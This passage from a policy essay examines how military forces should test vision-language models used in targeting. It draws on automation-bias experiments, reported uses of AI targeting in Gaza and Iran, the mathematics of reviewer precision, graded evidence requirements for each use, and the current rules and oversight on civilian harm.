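Kahn and colleagues compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age who had attended university. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. When the AI's advice was wrong on the easier images, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval 4.4 to 12.1) and the public 18.2 per cent (15.0 to 21.3). *Bending the Automation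 Bias Curve* (2023), an earlier survey of 9,000 adults, found that automation bias was highest among people who knew a little about AI and lower among those who knew nothing or a lot.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44 per cent of trials. This figure probably overstates the cadets' distrust. They describe counting only advice that contradicted the first answer, but their 516 cadet trials are close to the number of easy trials with AI advice that the design would produce (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524). The count therefore seems to include trials in which cadets were already right and the advice agreed with them, so they had no reason to change their answer.

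Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. But in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the same habit could lead cadets to defer to a model whose test record is impressive but irrelevant.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) is the largest military experiment, in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. They showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). A Carnegie Endowment article (2026), apparently about the same research, reports that approval of strikes was higher when human officers, not an AI, supplied the intelligence, and that more detailed information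 closed the gap. The article also reports no automation bias, with the caveat that this is a single study. Lower approval protects civilians only if reviewers refuse wrong targets more often than right ones. If added detail only makes reviewers approve more of both, it could do harm.

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker et al., 2026) reports the Australian experiment whose labels most resemble a VLM's. Participants decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labelled objects on the screen. In simple situations where participants trusted their own eyes, the labels had no significant effect. The result may not hold for distant or hazy images.

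Together, the experiments are fairly good evidence that trained people do not automatically obey a machine, but poor evidence about how someone behaves in the tenth hour of a shift when the system has been right all week. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving a model may therefore make its remaining mistakes harder for reviewers to catch.

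### How many errors a reviewer removes

In the earlier search of 10,000 vehicles, the model found 19 of 20 launchers and raised 200 false alarms. Suppose a reviewer removes 90 per cent of the false alarms and keeps every launcher. The remaining list has 20 false targets and 19 real ones:

precision = 19 / (19 + 20) = 49%

Half the entries on the list are still false alarms after a review that most managers would call excellent. To reach 90 per cent precision, the reviewer would have to remove 198 of the 200 false alarms.

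A second check is most effective when its errors are independent of the first. Let q_m be the model's false-positive rate, q_h the rate for a person working alone, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The probability that both call the same harmless vehicle a launcher is

P(both wrong) = q_m q_h + ρ √[q_m(1 − q_m) q_h(1 − q_h)]

If both rates are 2 per cent and ρ is zero, about 4 of the 9,980 harmless vehicles pass both checks. If ρ is 0.3, about 63 do, and precision falls from 83 to 23 per cent, although neither the person nor the model has become less accurate.

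The model and the analyst tend to make the same errors when they use the same evidence. A lorry carrying a long pipe can look like a launcher to both, especially in a blurred image. An outdated record can mislead both if it is used in the model's prompt and shown on the analyst's screen. An analyst who sees the model's label first may look for features that fit it, especially if the model also gives a plausible written explanation. Using a different sensor, checking a current record or having the analyst make a first judgement before seeing the label would reduce these shared errors more than adding a second analyst who looks at the same screen.

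An AI can also influence people's judgments after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its characteristic errors after the researchers took it away.

### Time to look: Gaza and Iran

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published accounts from six unnamed intelligence officers about Lavender, the Israeli system for marking suspected militants. The officers said it had marked up to 37,000 people and that the military knew from a sample that about 10 per cent of its identifications were wrong. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male.

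The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions. Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, Kahn and colleagues think the claim that decisions took seconds was probably incorrect. In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

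These accounts may partly describe different things, since the military described what its rules required and the officers described what some people did. If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked, and checking their sex would have removed almost none of the men among them. How serious a 20-second check is depends on what the reviewer checks and whether someone else has already done the slower work. Records of review times could settle much of the dispute, but the military has not published any.

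According to Opinio Juris, the United States credited AI-enabled systems with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day in Iran, and American forces carried out more strikes there in the first 100 hours than in the first six months against Islamic State. The reported total of 13,000 targets struck in 38 days averages 342 a day, so the higher figure describes either the opening of the campaign or the number of targets nominated. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, as saying that AI can reduce processes that took hours or even days to seconds, though he was not necessarily talking about the review of targets.

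The time available to review each target depends heavily on the number of reviewers. If 20 people each spend a full 12-hour day reviewing 1,000 targets, they have 14 minutes per target. A staff of 2,000 would have 24 hours of work available per target. Low precision also reduces the time available. At the launcher search's 9 per cent precision, finding 342 real targets means reviewing about 3,900 alerts, which leaves the 20 reviewers less than four minutes per alert. These figures are only illustrations, because the number of people who reviewed targets in the Iran campaign is not public.

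*The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (Viveros Álvarez, 2024) argues that speed and scale increase automation bias until review amounts to pressing a button. The paper offers no measurements, and the military experiments give its argument only limited support. But reviewers can also fail without automation bias, because they run out of time. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

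### Measuring whether review works

Opinio Juris argues that evaluators should test the model, data, interface, operators and pace of work together. Four measurements can cover most of this testing.

The most direct way to measure how well reviewers catch errors is to insert false targets into their queue, without telling them which they are, and count how many they approve. Airports test screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The false targets have to resemble the model's own confident mistakes, such as lorries carrying pipes or schools with an outdated military label, and software must block them from reaching a weapon. If reviewers reject 90 of 100 independent false targets, the 95 per cent interval for their true rejection rate is about 82 to 95 per cent. Testers should also insert real targets, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every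 false one.

Override rates, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, are easier to collect because the system can log them. They are of little use unless compared with the model's precision. In the launcher search, a perfect reviewer would reject 200 of 219 alerts, or 91 per cent, so a 5 per cent rate would be alarming. But a reviewer who rejected 91 per cent at random would match that rate but approve only about 2 of the 19 launchers, along with about 17 false alarms. Auditors therefore need to determine whether the model was right in a sample of both rejected and approved alerts.

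Time per case can show that a review was impossible, but not that it was good. A reviewer may need only ten seconds to reject a combine harvester as a target, but far longer to establish who lives in a house. The distribution of review times is more informative than the average, because a few long cases can raise the average. If reviewers catch 90 per cent of seeded errors when they spend three minutes and 50 per cent when they spend 30 seconds, a commander can see how many more errors they are likely to miss at a faster tempo.

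Finally, testers should randomly assign similar analysts to work with or without the model on the same images. An overall average can hide the cases that matter most, as in this invented example of a model that is right 90 per cent of the time:

| | Analysts alone | Analysts with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the model gets right | 81% correct | 93% correct |
| Cases the model gets wrong | 75% correct | 45% correct |
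| All cases | 80% correct | 88% correct |

The model improves the analysts' accuracy overall, but it also leads them to abandon many correct answers. In the last row, analysts with the model do slightly worse than the model alone, so their review lowers accuracy on average even though it catches 45 per cent of the model's errors. Whether that is acceptable depends on which errors they catch. The group without the model should consist of analysts who have not used it recently, because recent users may repeat its mistakes.

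## The evidence to require for each use

How much testing a force should demand depends on what happens after the model answers. A wrong answer wastes a few minutes when an analyst is searching old photographs, but nobody may be able to correct it when the model is guiding a munition. The requirements below therefore get stricter across four uses: searching archived imagery, alerting an analyst to something in new imagery, nominating a target, and making the final recognition before or during an attack.

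For each use, the developer should have to prove a specific claim. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) criticises discussions of military AI for neglecting a method long used in safety-critical fields, which is to judge a system against a "scoped and falsifiable claim". "The model recognises launchers" is too vague for any test to disprove. A testable claim would be that a named version, with a fixed prompt, wrongly flags fewer than 2 in 10,000 civilian vehicles in daylight drone images taken from up to 2,000 metres.

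In the table, L marks a requirement that serves a legal duty, although no treaty prescribes the test itself. T marks a requirement based on faults found in testing. J marks a judgement on which reasonable people could differ, and all the figures are judgements.

| Evidence | Archive search | Analyst alert | Target nomination | Final recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of known objects that the search returns (T) | The same, plus false alarms per shift at the expected base rate (T) | At least 90% precision at the expected base rate, before review (J) | Upper bound on false matches below a limit set before the test (J) |
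| Grounding | A link to the image and the marked region (J) | Tests with missing and wrong images (T) | All five grounding tests, with the database label withheld (T) | The same tests on the weapon's own sensor and model (T) |
| Protected classes | None for general analysis (J) | False alarms listed by what the objects really were (T) | A separate error rate for each class, and for sites whose use has changed (L) | The same, including surrendering and wounded people (L) |
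| Operating conditions | Sensors and regions in the test images (T) | A separate result for each common condition (T) | No nominations from untested conditions (J) | The same, plus decoys and deliberate deception (T) |
| Confidence | Scores that rank good results first (T) | Scores that fall when accuracy falls (T) | Calibration in each condition, and a tested "cannot tell" option (T) | No attack when the score is low or the image unclear (L) |
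| Human review | An analyst opens the image before using the result (J) | Analysts do better with the alerts than without (T) | Reviewers reject at least 90% of seeded errors at wartime pace (J) | A person checks a current image wherever that is feasible and would add certainty (L) |
| Result that bars the use (J) | Nobody has measured the misses, or staff copy results into target lists | Alerts outrun the time to review them | Any protected class exceeds its limit, or the label is the only evidence | Any condition is untested, any protected class exceeds its limit, or the target's status depends on facts the image cannot show |

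### One model in four uses

The model in the launcher search found 19 of 20 launchers among 10,000 vehicles and raised 200 false alarms. This is a good result for an archive search, because the analyst opens 219 images instead of 10,000. The main danger is a missed launcher, since an analyst may write "no launchers at this base" when the search returns nothing. Testers can measure misses by mixing images of known launchers into the archive and counting how many the search returns. This works better than checking a random sample of the unflagged images, because only one of the 9,781 unflagged vehicles is a launcher.

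The same model may also be good enough for alerts. At three minutes each, 219 alerts take about 11 hours, or one analyst's shift. If the imagery triples but the number of analysts stays the same, they have one minute for each alert. A force should set a maximum number of alerts per analyst and stop relying on the system when alerts exceed that number. It should also check that analysts still look at imagery the model doesn't flag.

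The model fails badly as a source of target nominations because only 9 per cent of its alerts are right. Suppose 90 per cent of an improved version's nominations are right, and reviewers then reject 90 per cent of the false ones and keep all the real ones. About 99 per cent of the final list would be correct, but a list of 13,000 targets, the number reportedly struck in Iran, would still include about 130 wrong ones. The table therefore requires more than the label before a target is nominated, including a second source that doesn't depend on the image, a record that has not expired, and a comparison with the no-strike list.

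A VLM needs much less supporting evidence if it can only stop an attack. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 approved targets have turned into civilian sites. A mediocre model, given recent images, correctly flags 6 of them and wrongly flags 50 of the other targets. Staff reopen 56 files and avoid 6 wrongful strikes, which easily justifies a few days' work. But 4 civilian sites remain among the 944 unflagged targets. If staff treat unflagged targets as confirmed and drop their own checks, the model could do more harm than good.

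Final recognition is the hardest use to justify, because there may be no later check. Suppose a munition searches an area with one launcher and 50 civilian vehicles. With the original false-positive rate of 2 per cent, it would on average wrongly match one civilian vehicle, so about half of its matches would be wrong. With the rate of 0.021 per cent calculated earlier, about 1 per cent would be wrong. This share depends on how many civilian vehicles are in the area, so any approval has to limit where and when the weapon may search.

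No published test of a VLM appears to come close to meeting the requirements in the last column. On present evidence, a force should not let a VLM make the final recognition by itself. A narrow exception might eventually be possible for objects that are military by nature, such as warships, in places known to have no civilians. An exception for people would be much harder to justify, because a soldier can surrender between the last image and the impact.

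### Keeping a test result valid

A test result applies to one configuration: the model's weights, the prompt, the way software cuts up the image, and the sensor. The force should freeze all of these and give the combination a version number. If the model is commercial, the contract must stop the supplier from changing or withdrawing that version without warning. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) similarly requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also requires them to supply the most advanced models "without delay", which will make it harder to keep any version frozen for long.

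Each use of the model should leave a log entry with the image, prompt, model version, output, confidence score, reviewer's decision and, if somebody later establishes it, what the image actually showed. Without these entries, investigators would have to reconstruct a mistake from memory. Incident reports should include near misses, such as when the model marks a clinic as a target and a reviewer catches it, because a tired reviewer might miss the same error.

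Logs also allow a simple alarm. Suppose the force approved the model on the basis that it wrongly flags no more than 2 in 10,000 civilian vehicles, and auditors check 5,000 such vehicles from the field each month. They should expect one false alarm. If the rate has not changed, they will find four or more only about 2 per cent of the time:

P(X ≥ 4) = 1 − e⁻¹(1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6) ≈ 0.019

A rule that suspends nominations at four would therefore stop a sound model about once every four years. It would detect a large deterioration quickly but could take many months to detect a small one.

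Testers should retest without waiting for the alarm when there is a new model version or prompt, a new sensor, a new region or season, a new target type, or signs that the enemy has changed its camouflage or decoys. Testers should add fresh images to the old set, because developers who see the same test repeatedly tend to tune the model to it. Whether a change also needs a new legal review depends on how it affects the results that the original review relied on.

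### What current rules ask of decision support

The best-known American rules apply mainly to weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. After a system enters service, its owners must test changes and monitor for shifts in the environment, the input data and how people use it. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive this for urgent military need.

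The directive covers semi-autonomous weapons, whose software may find potential targets, point them out to an operator and rank those already selected, as long as the operator chooses what to attack. A VLM in the control station of an armed drone would therefore need testing under the directive, but not the senior approvals. The same VLM on a targeting staff's screen probably falls outside the directive, which excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". A munition that looks for any tank of a given model counts as autonomous, because a type of tank is not a "specific target group" under the directive.

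The directive requires testing to meet a "sufficient standard consistent with the potential consequences" of striking something by mistake, but it gives no maximum error rate. It does require officials to oversee research to establish minimum thresholds for reliability, so its drafters evidently thought thresholds would be useful.

NSPM-11, signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue an updated directive and ordered annual reviews. In mid-August, about three weeks before the deadline, the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 version. It is unclear whether an update has appeared since. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the whole chain of software leading to a strike should itself count as a weapon system. That would close the gap for decision support, but it could also put many software updates through a process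 designed for missiles.

Other rules already cover decision support in general terms:

| Rules | Do they cover a VLM that advises a targeting staff? | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Probably only as part of a weapon system | Realistic testing, retesting and monitoring |
| Pentagon AI ethical principles (2020) | Yes | Well-defined uses, with testing for those uses throughout the system's life |
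| Pentagon AI strategy (January 2026) | Yes | Faster adoption, and measures of the effect on missions |
| NSPM-11 (June 2026) | Yes | Reliable and robust systems, and standard test methods |
| British defence directive JSP 936 (2024) | Yes | Risk assessment, assurance throughout the system's life, and senior approval for the riskiest projects |
| NATO principles of responsible use (2021) | Yes | Lawful use, traceability, and testing for well-defined uses |

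None of these appears to set an error rate for target recognition. The British directive comes closest to a graded system, because the level of approval it requires rises with the risk. NATO's principles matter in practice because the alliance bought its own version of the Maven Smart System in 2025. Its requirement for "well-defined uses" is demanding for a VLM, because a model that answers any question about any image has no defined use until the force chooses one and blocks the others.

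NSPM-11 defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Few of the image models in the published tests would meet a strict reading of that definition. The memorandum ordered standard test methods for AI in national security within 120 days, but allows classified versions. The 2026 defence act also requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Either the test methods or the framework could turn general principles into required measurements.

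The 2026 strategy emphasizes speed. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, the strategy calls for an "AI first" force, with models free of any usage policy that might limit lawful military applications. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a matching policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use". If a supplier cannot restrict a model to archive search, only the force's own rules can keep it out of target nomination.

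### Who is left to enforce the rules

A Pentagon manual from December 2024 covers the operational testing of AI-enabled systems, including some that are not weapons. Its enforcement depends largely on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an office that checks whether major systems work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and said the cuts would remove redundant work. The armed services do most of the testing themselves, but the cuts leave fewer independent people to question the results while the number of AI projects is growing.

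The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from roughly 40 people to nine during 2025, according to official figures cited by Opinio Juris. The reported 90 per cent cut probably refers to staff working on civilian harm across the armed forces. In *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report, Toh and Ayoub (2026) argue that the two sets of cuts make it harder to be sure that AI-supported weapons will work as promised without excessive harm to civilians.

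Pentagon components reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, according to GAO. GAO found that the office responsible for overseeing AI lacked enough suitable staff, and recommended that the office define who does what in its forum for resolving problems and how often the forum meets. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) reports that officials told auditors that projects do not always follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines closely. The projects surveyed included target recognition, but the target-recognition projects were not necessarily among those that fell short.

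### A fixed limit or a comparison with people

A fixed error limit is easy to audit, but critics can fairly object that it doesn't account for how well people do the same task. Suppose trained analysts wrongly flag 3 per cent of civilian lorries in haze and a model wrongly flags 2 per cent. Rejecting the model for exceeding a 1 per cent limit would leave the task to the analysts, who make more errors. These critics would instead require the model to do no worse than trained people on the same images.

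However, comparing error rates does not account for scale. Analysts who check 500 vehicles a day and wrongly flag 1 per cent of them produce five false alarms. A model with half that error rate that scans 50,000 vehicles a day produces 250. Analysts also differ in the mistakes they make, while every copy of a model may mislabel the same kind of ambulance.

The force could also make the test easier for the model by comparing it with people who perform poorly. Analysts given 20 seconds per image will set a lower standard than analysts given ten minutes. At 5,000 metres, where a vehicle is too blurred to identify reliably, a model may match people only because both are guessing.

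"No worse" needs a margin too, because no finite test can prove that two error rates are equal. If the model and the analysts label separate sets of n images with error rates p_m and p_h, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that the model is no more than δ worse when

(p_m − p_h) + 1.645 √{[p_m(1 − p_m) + p_h(1 − p_h)] / n} < δ

If the model and the analysts are each tested on 500 images and both have an observed error rate of 5 per cent, δ is about 2.3 percentage points, so the model's true error rate could still be nearly one and a half times the analysts'. Reducing δ to one point takes about 2,600 images each. Testing both on the same images usually reduces the number needed, because some images are hard for everyone.

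The two standards work better together, and a model that nominates targets should have to meet both. Fixed limits should apply to protected classes and to the total number of false nominations, because poor human performance is a reason to gather more information before a strike, not to accept more strikes on clinics. The human comparison suits missed targets and ordinary confusions between vehicle types.

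### Testing first or learning in the field

Supporters of fast fielding have a strong argument. No test range can reproduce the camouflage an adversary will use next month, and a model held back until it is perfect will be out of date when it is fielded. Directive 3000.09 requires tests to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data. Delay can also lead to deaths among a force's own troops and among civilians whom a better image check might have protected.

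But fast fielding also creates risks for the force's own side. Senator Gallego (2026), in a letter to Hegseth about the updated directive, warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and harm to civilians in countries that host American forces. The United States could lose access to bases after such an incident, and an adversary might deliberately trick a hastily fielded system into causing one. Gallego asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations.

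Battlefield experience is also less informative than it sounds, because the target's true identity often remains unknown. Nobody may inspect the wreck after a strike, and a crew that believes it hit a launcher will record a success. A model trained on the Scud kills claimed in 1991 would have learned to label tanker trucks as launchers. Some faults do show up quickly. According to Toh and Ayoub, American start-ups' drones in Ukraine proved error-prone and easy to defeat with fairly basic jamming. But units learned this by losing drones, and a wrong target recommendation may leave no such obvious sign.

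A shadow trial avoids part of the dilemma. The model runs on live imagery, but the people choosing targets don't see its answers, and a separate team later compares those answers with what it can establish independently. This gives the developers current images without exposing anyone to the model's mistakes. A shadow trial can't measure how reviewers respond to the model, so exercises with deliberately planted errors have to test that.

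Delay also does less harm when approval is graded. Archive search can begin after modest testing, and the force can meanwhile collect evidence for alerts and nominations. In an emergency, a commander could reasonably use an incompletely tested model for alerts and add reviewers. There is much less reason to waive tests on protected sites for planned targets that have stood in the same place for years.

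### Secrecy and outside audit

Armed forces have a real reason to hide test results, because an enemy who learns that a model fails in snow or from a steep angle will plan around it. But American officials have also withheld information that would reveal little about how to fool a sensor. In 2023 they repeatedly refused to say which weapons had gone through the senior review under Directive 3000.09, or when, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

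Toh and Ayoub argue that Congress and the public often lack basic information about whether these systems are safe and effective. They also question whether the Pentagon has the data it needs, because companies own many of the systems. The contract should therefore give government testers access to the frozen model, its confidence data and as much as possible about its training images. Khlaaf and colleagues go further and would consider separating military AI from commercial models, partly because commercial models give attackers more ways in. Separation would remove some risks, but it would also remove much of the broad training that makes VLMs useful.

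Auditors with security clearances could examine the full results and publish a short account stating the approved use, the date and type of tests, whether the model met each limit, and how many serious incidents followed. The detailed failure conditions would stay secret. Outsiders would have to trust the auditors, but would no longer depend entirely on the office that wants to field the system.

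### Whether AI has reduced civilian harm

NSPM-11 claims that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". This is plausible, because software can find a school that a tired analyst overlooks, or identify one vehicle so that a force does not have to bomb a whole depot. But "precise" often means that a weapon lands where someone aimed it, as the missiles at Minab did, according to the UN mission's findings.

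Airwars, a British organisation that investigates civilian casualties, documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days of the war, according to Opinio Juris. In an Intercept article produced with Airwars, Shabibi argues that no evidence supports the claim that Project Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The article's headline says that civilian deaths rose when the US military introduced AI.

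Deaths can rise even if each strike becomes safer. Total deaths D are the number of strikes N multiplied by the average number of deaths per strike h:

D = N × h

If software halves h but lets a force carry out three times as many strikes, deaths rise by 50 per cent. Advocates would cite the lower h and critics the higher D, and both figures would be correct. The total matters more for civilians, although some of the extra strikes might have happened later without the software.

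The death count for Iran is not enough to calculate h for AI-supported American strikes. Israel was also bombing Iran, so dividing 1,700 deaths by 13,000 American targets would mix two campaigns. The count also does not show which targets software had nominated. A rise in deaths over time could have causes other than AI, including a move from desert to cities, larger bombs or looser rules on when to fire. The Pentagon was expanding Maven while it cut the staff who protect civilians, so either change or both could explain a rise in deaths.

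Crude comparisons can also favour AI. Opinio Juris cites a reported average of 300 civilian deaths a day during the opening campaign in Iraq in 2003, while the Airwars figure for Iran works out at about 42 a day. This difference is poor evidence that software saves lives, because Iraq also involved a ground invasion and the two counts may use different methods.

A useful study would compare targets that staff developed with and without the software, matched by type, surroundings, weapon and time available. Better still, the Pentagon could introduce a new function to some units before others, in random order, and compare civilian deaths per strike and in total. It would need outside casualty reports as well as its own strike logs, because the force that carried out a strike may not know or acknowledge whom it killed.
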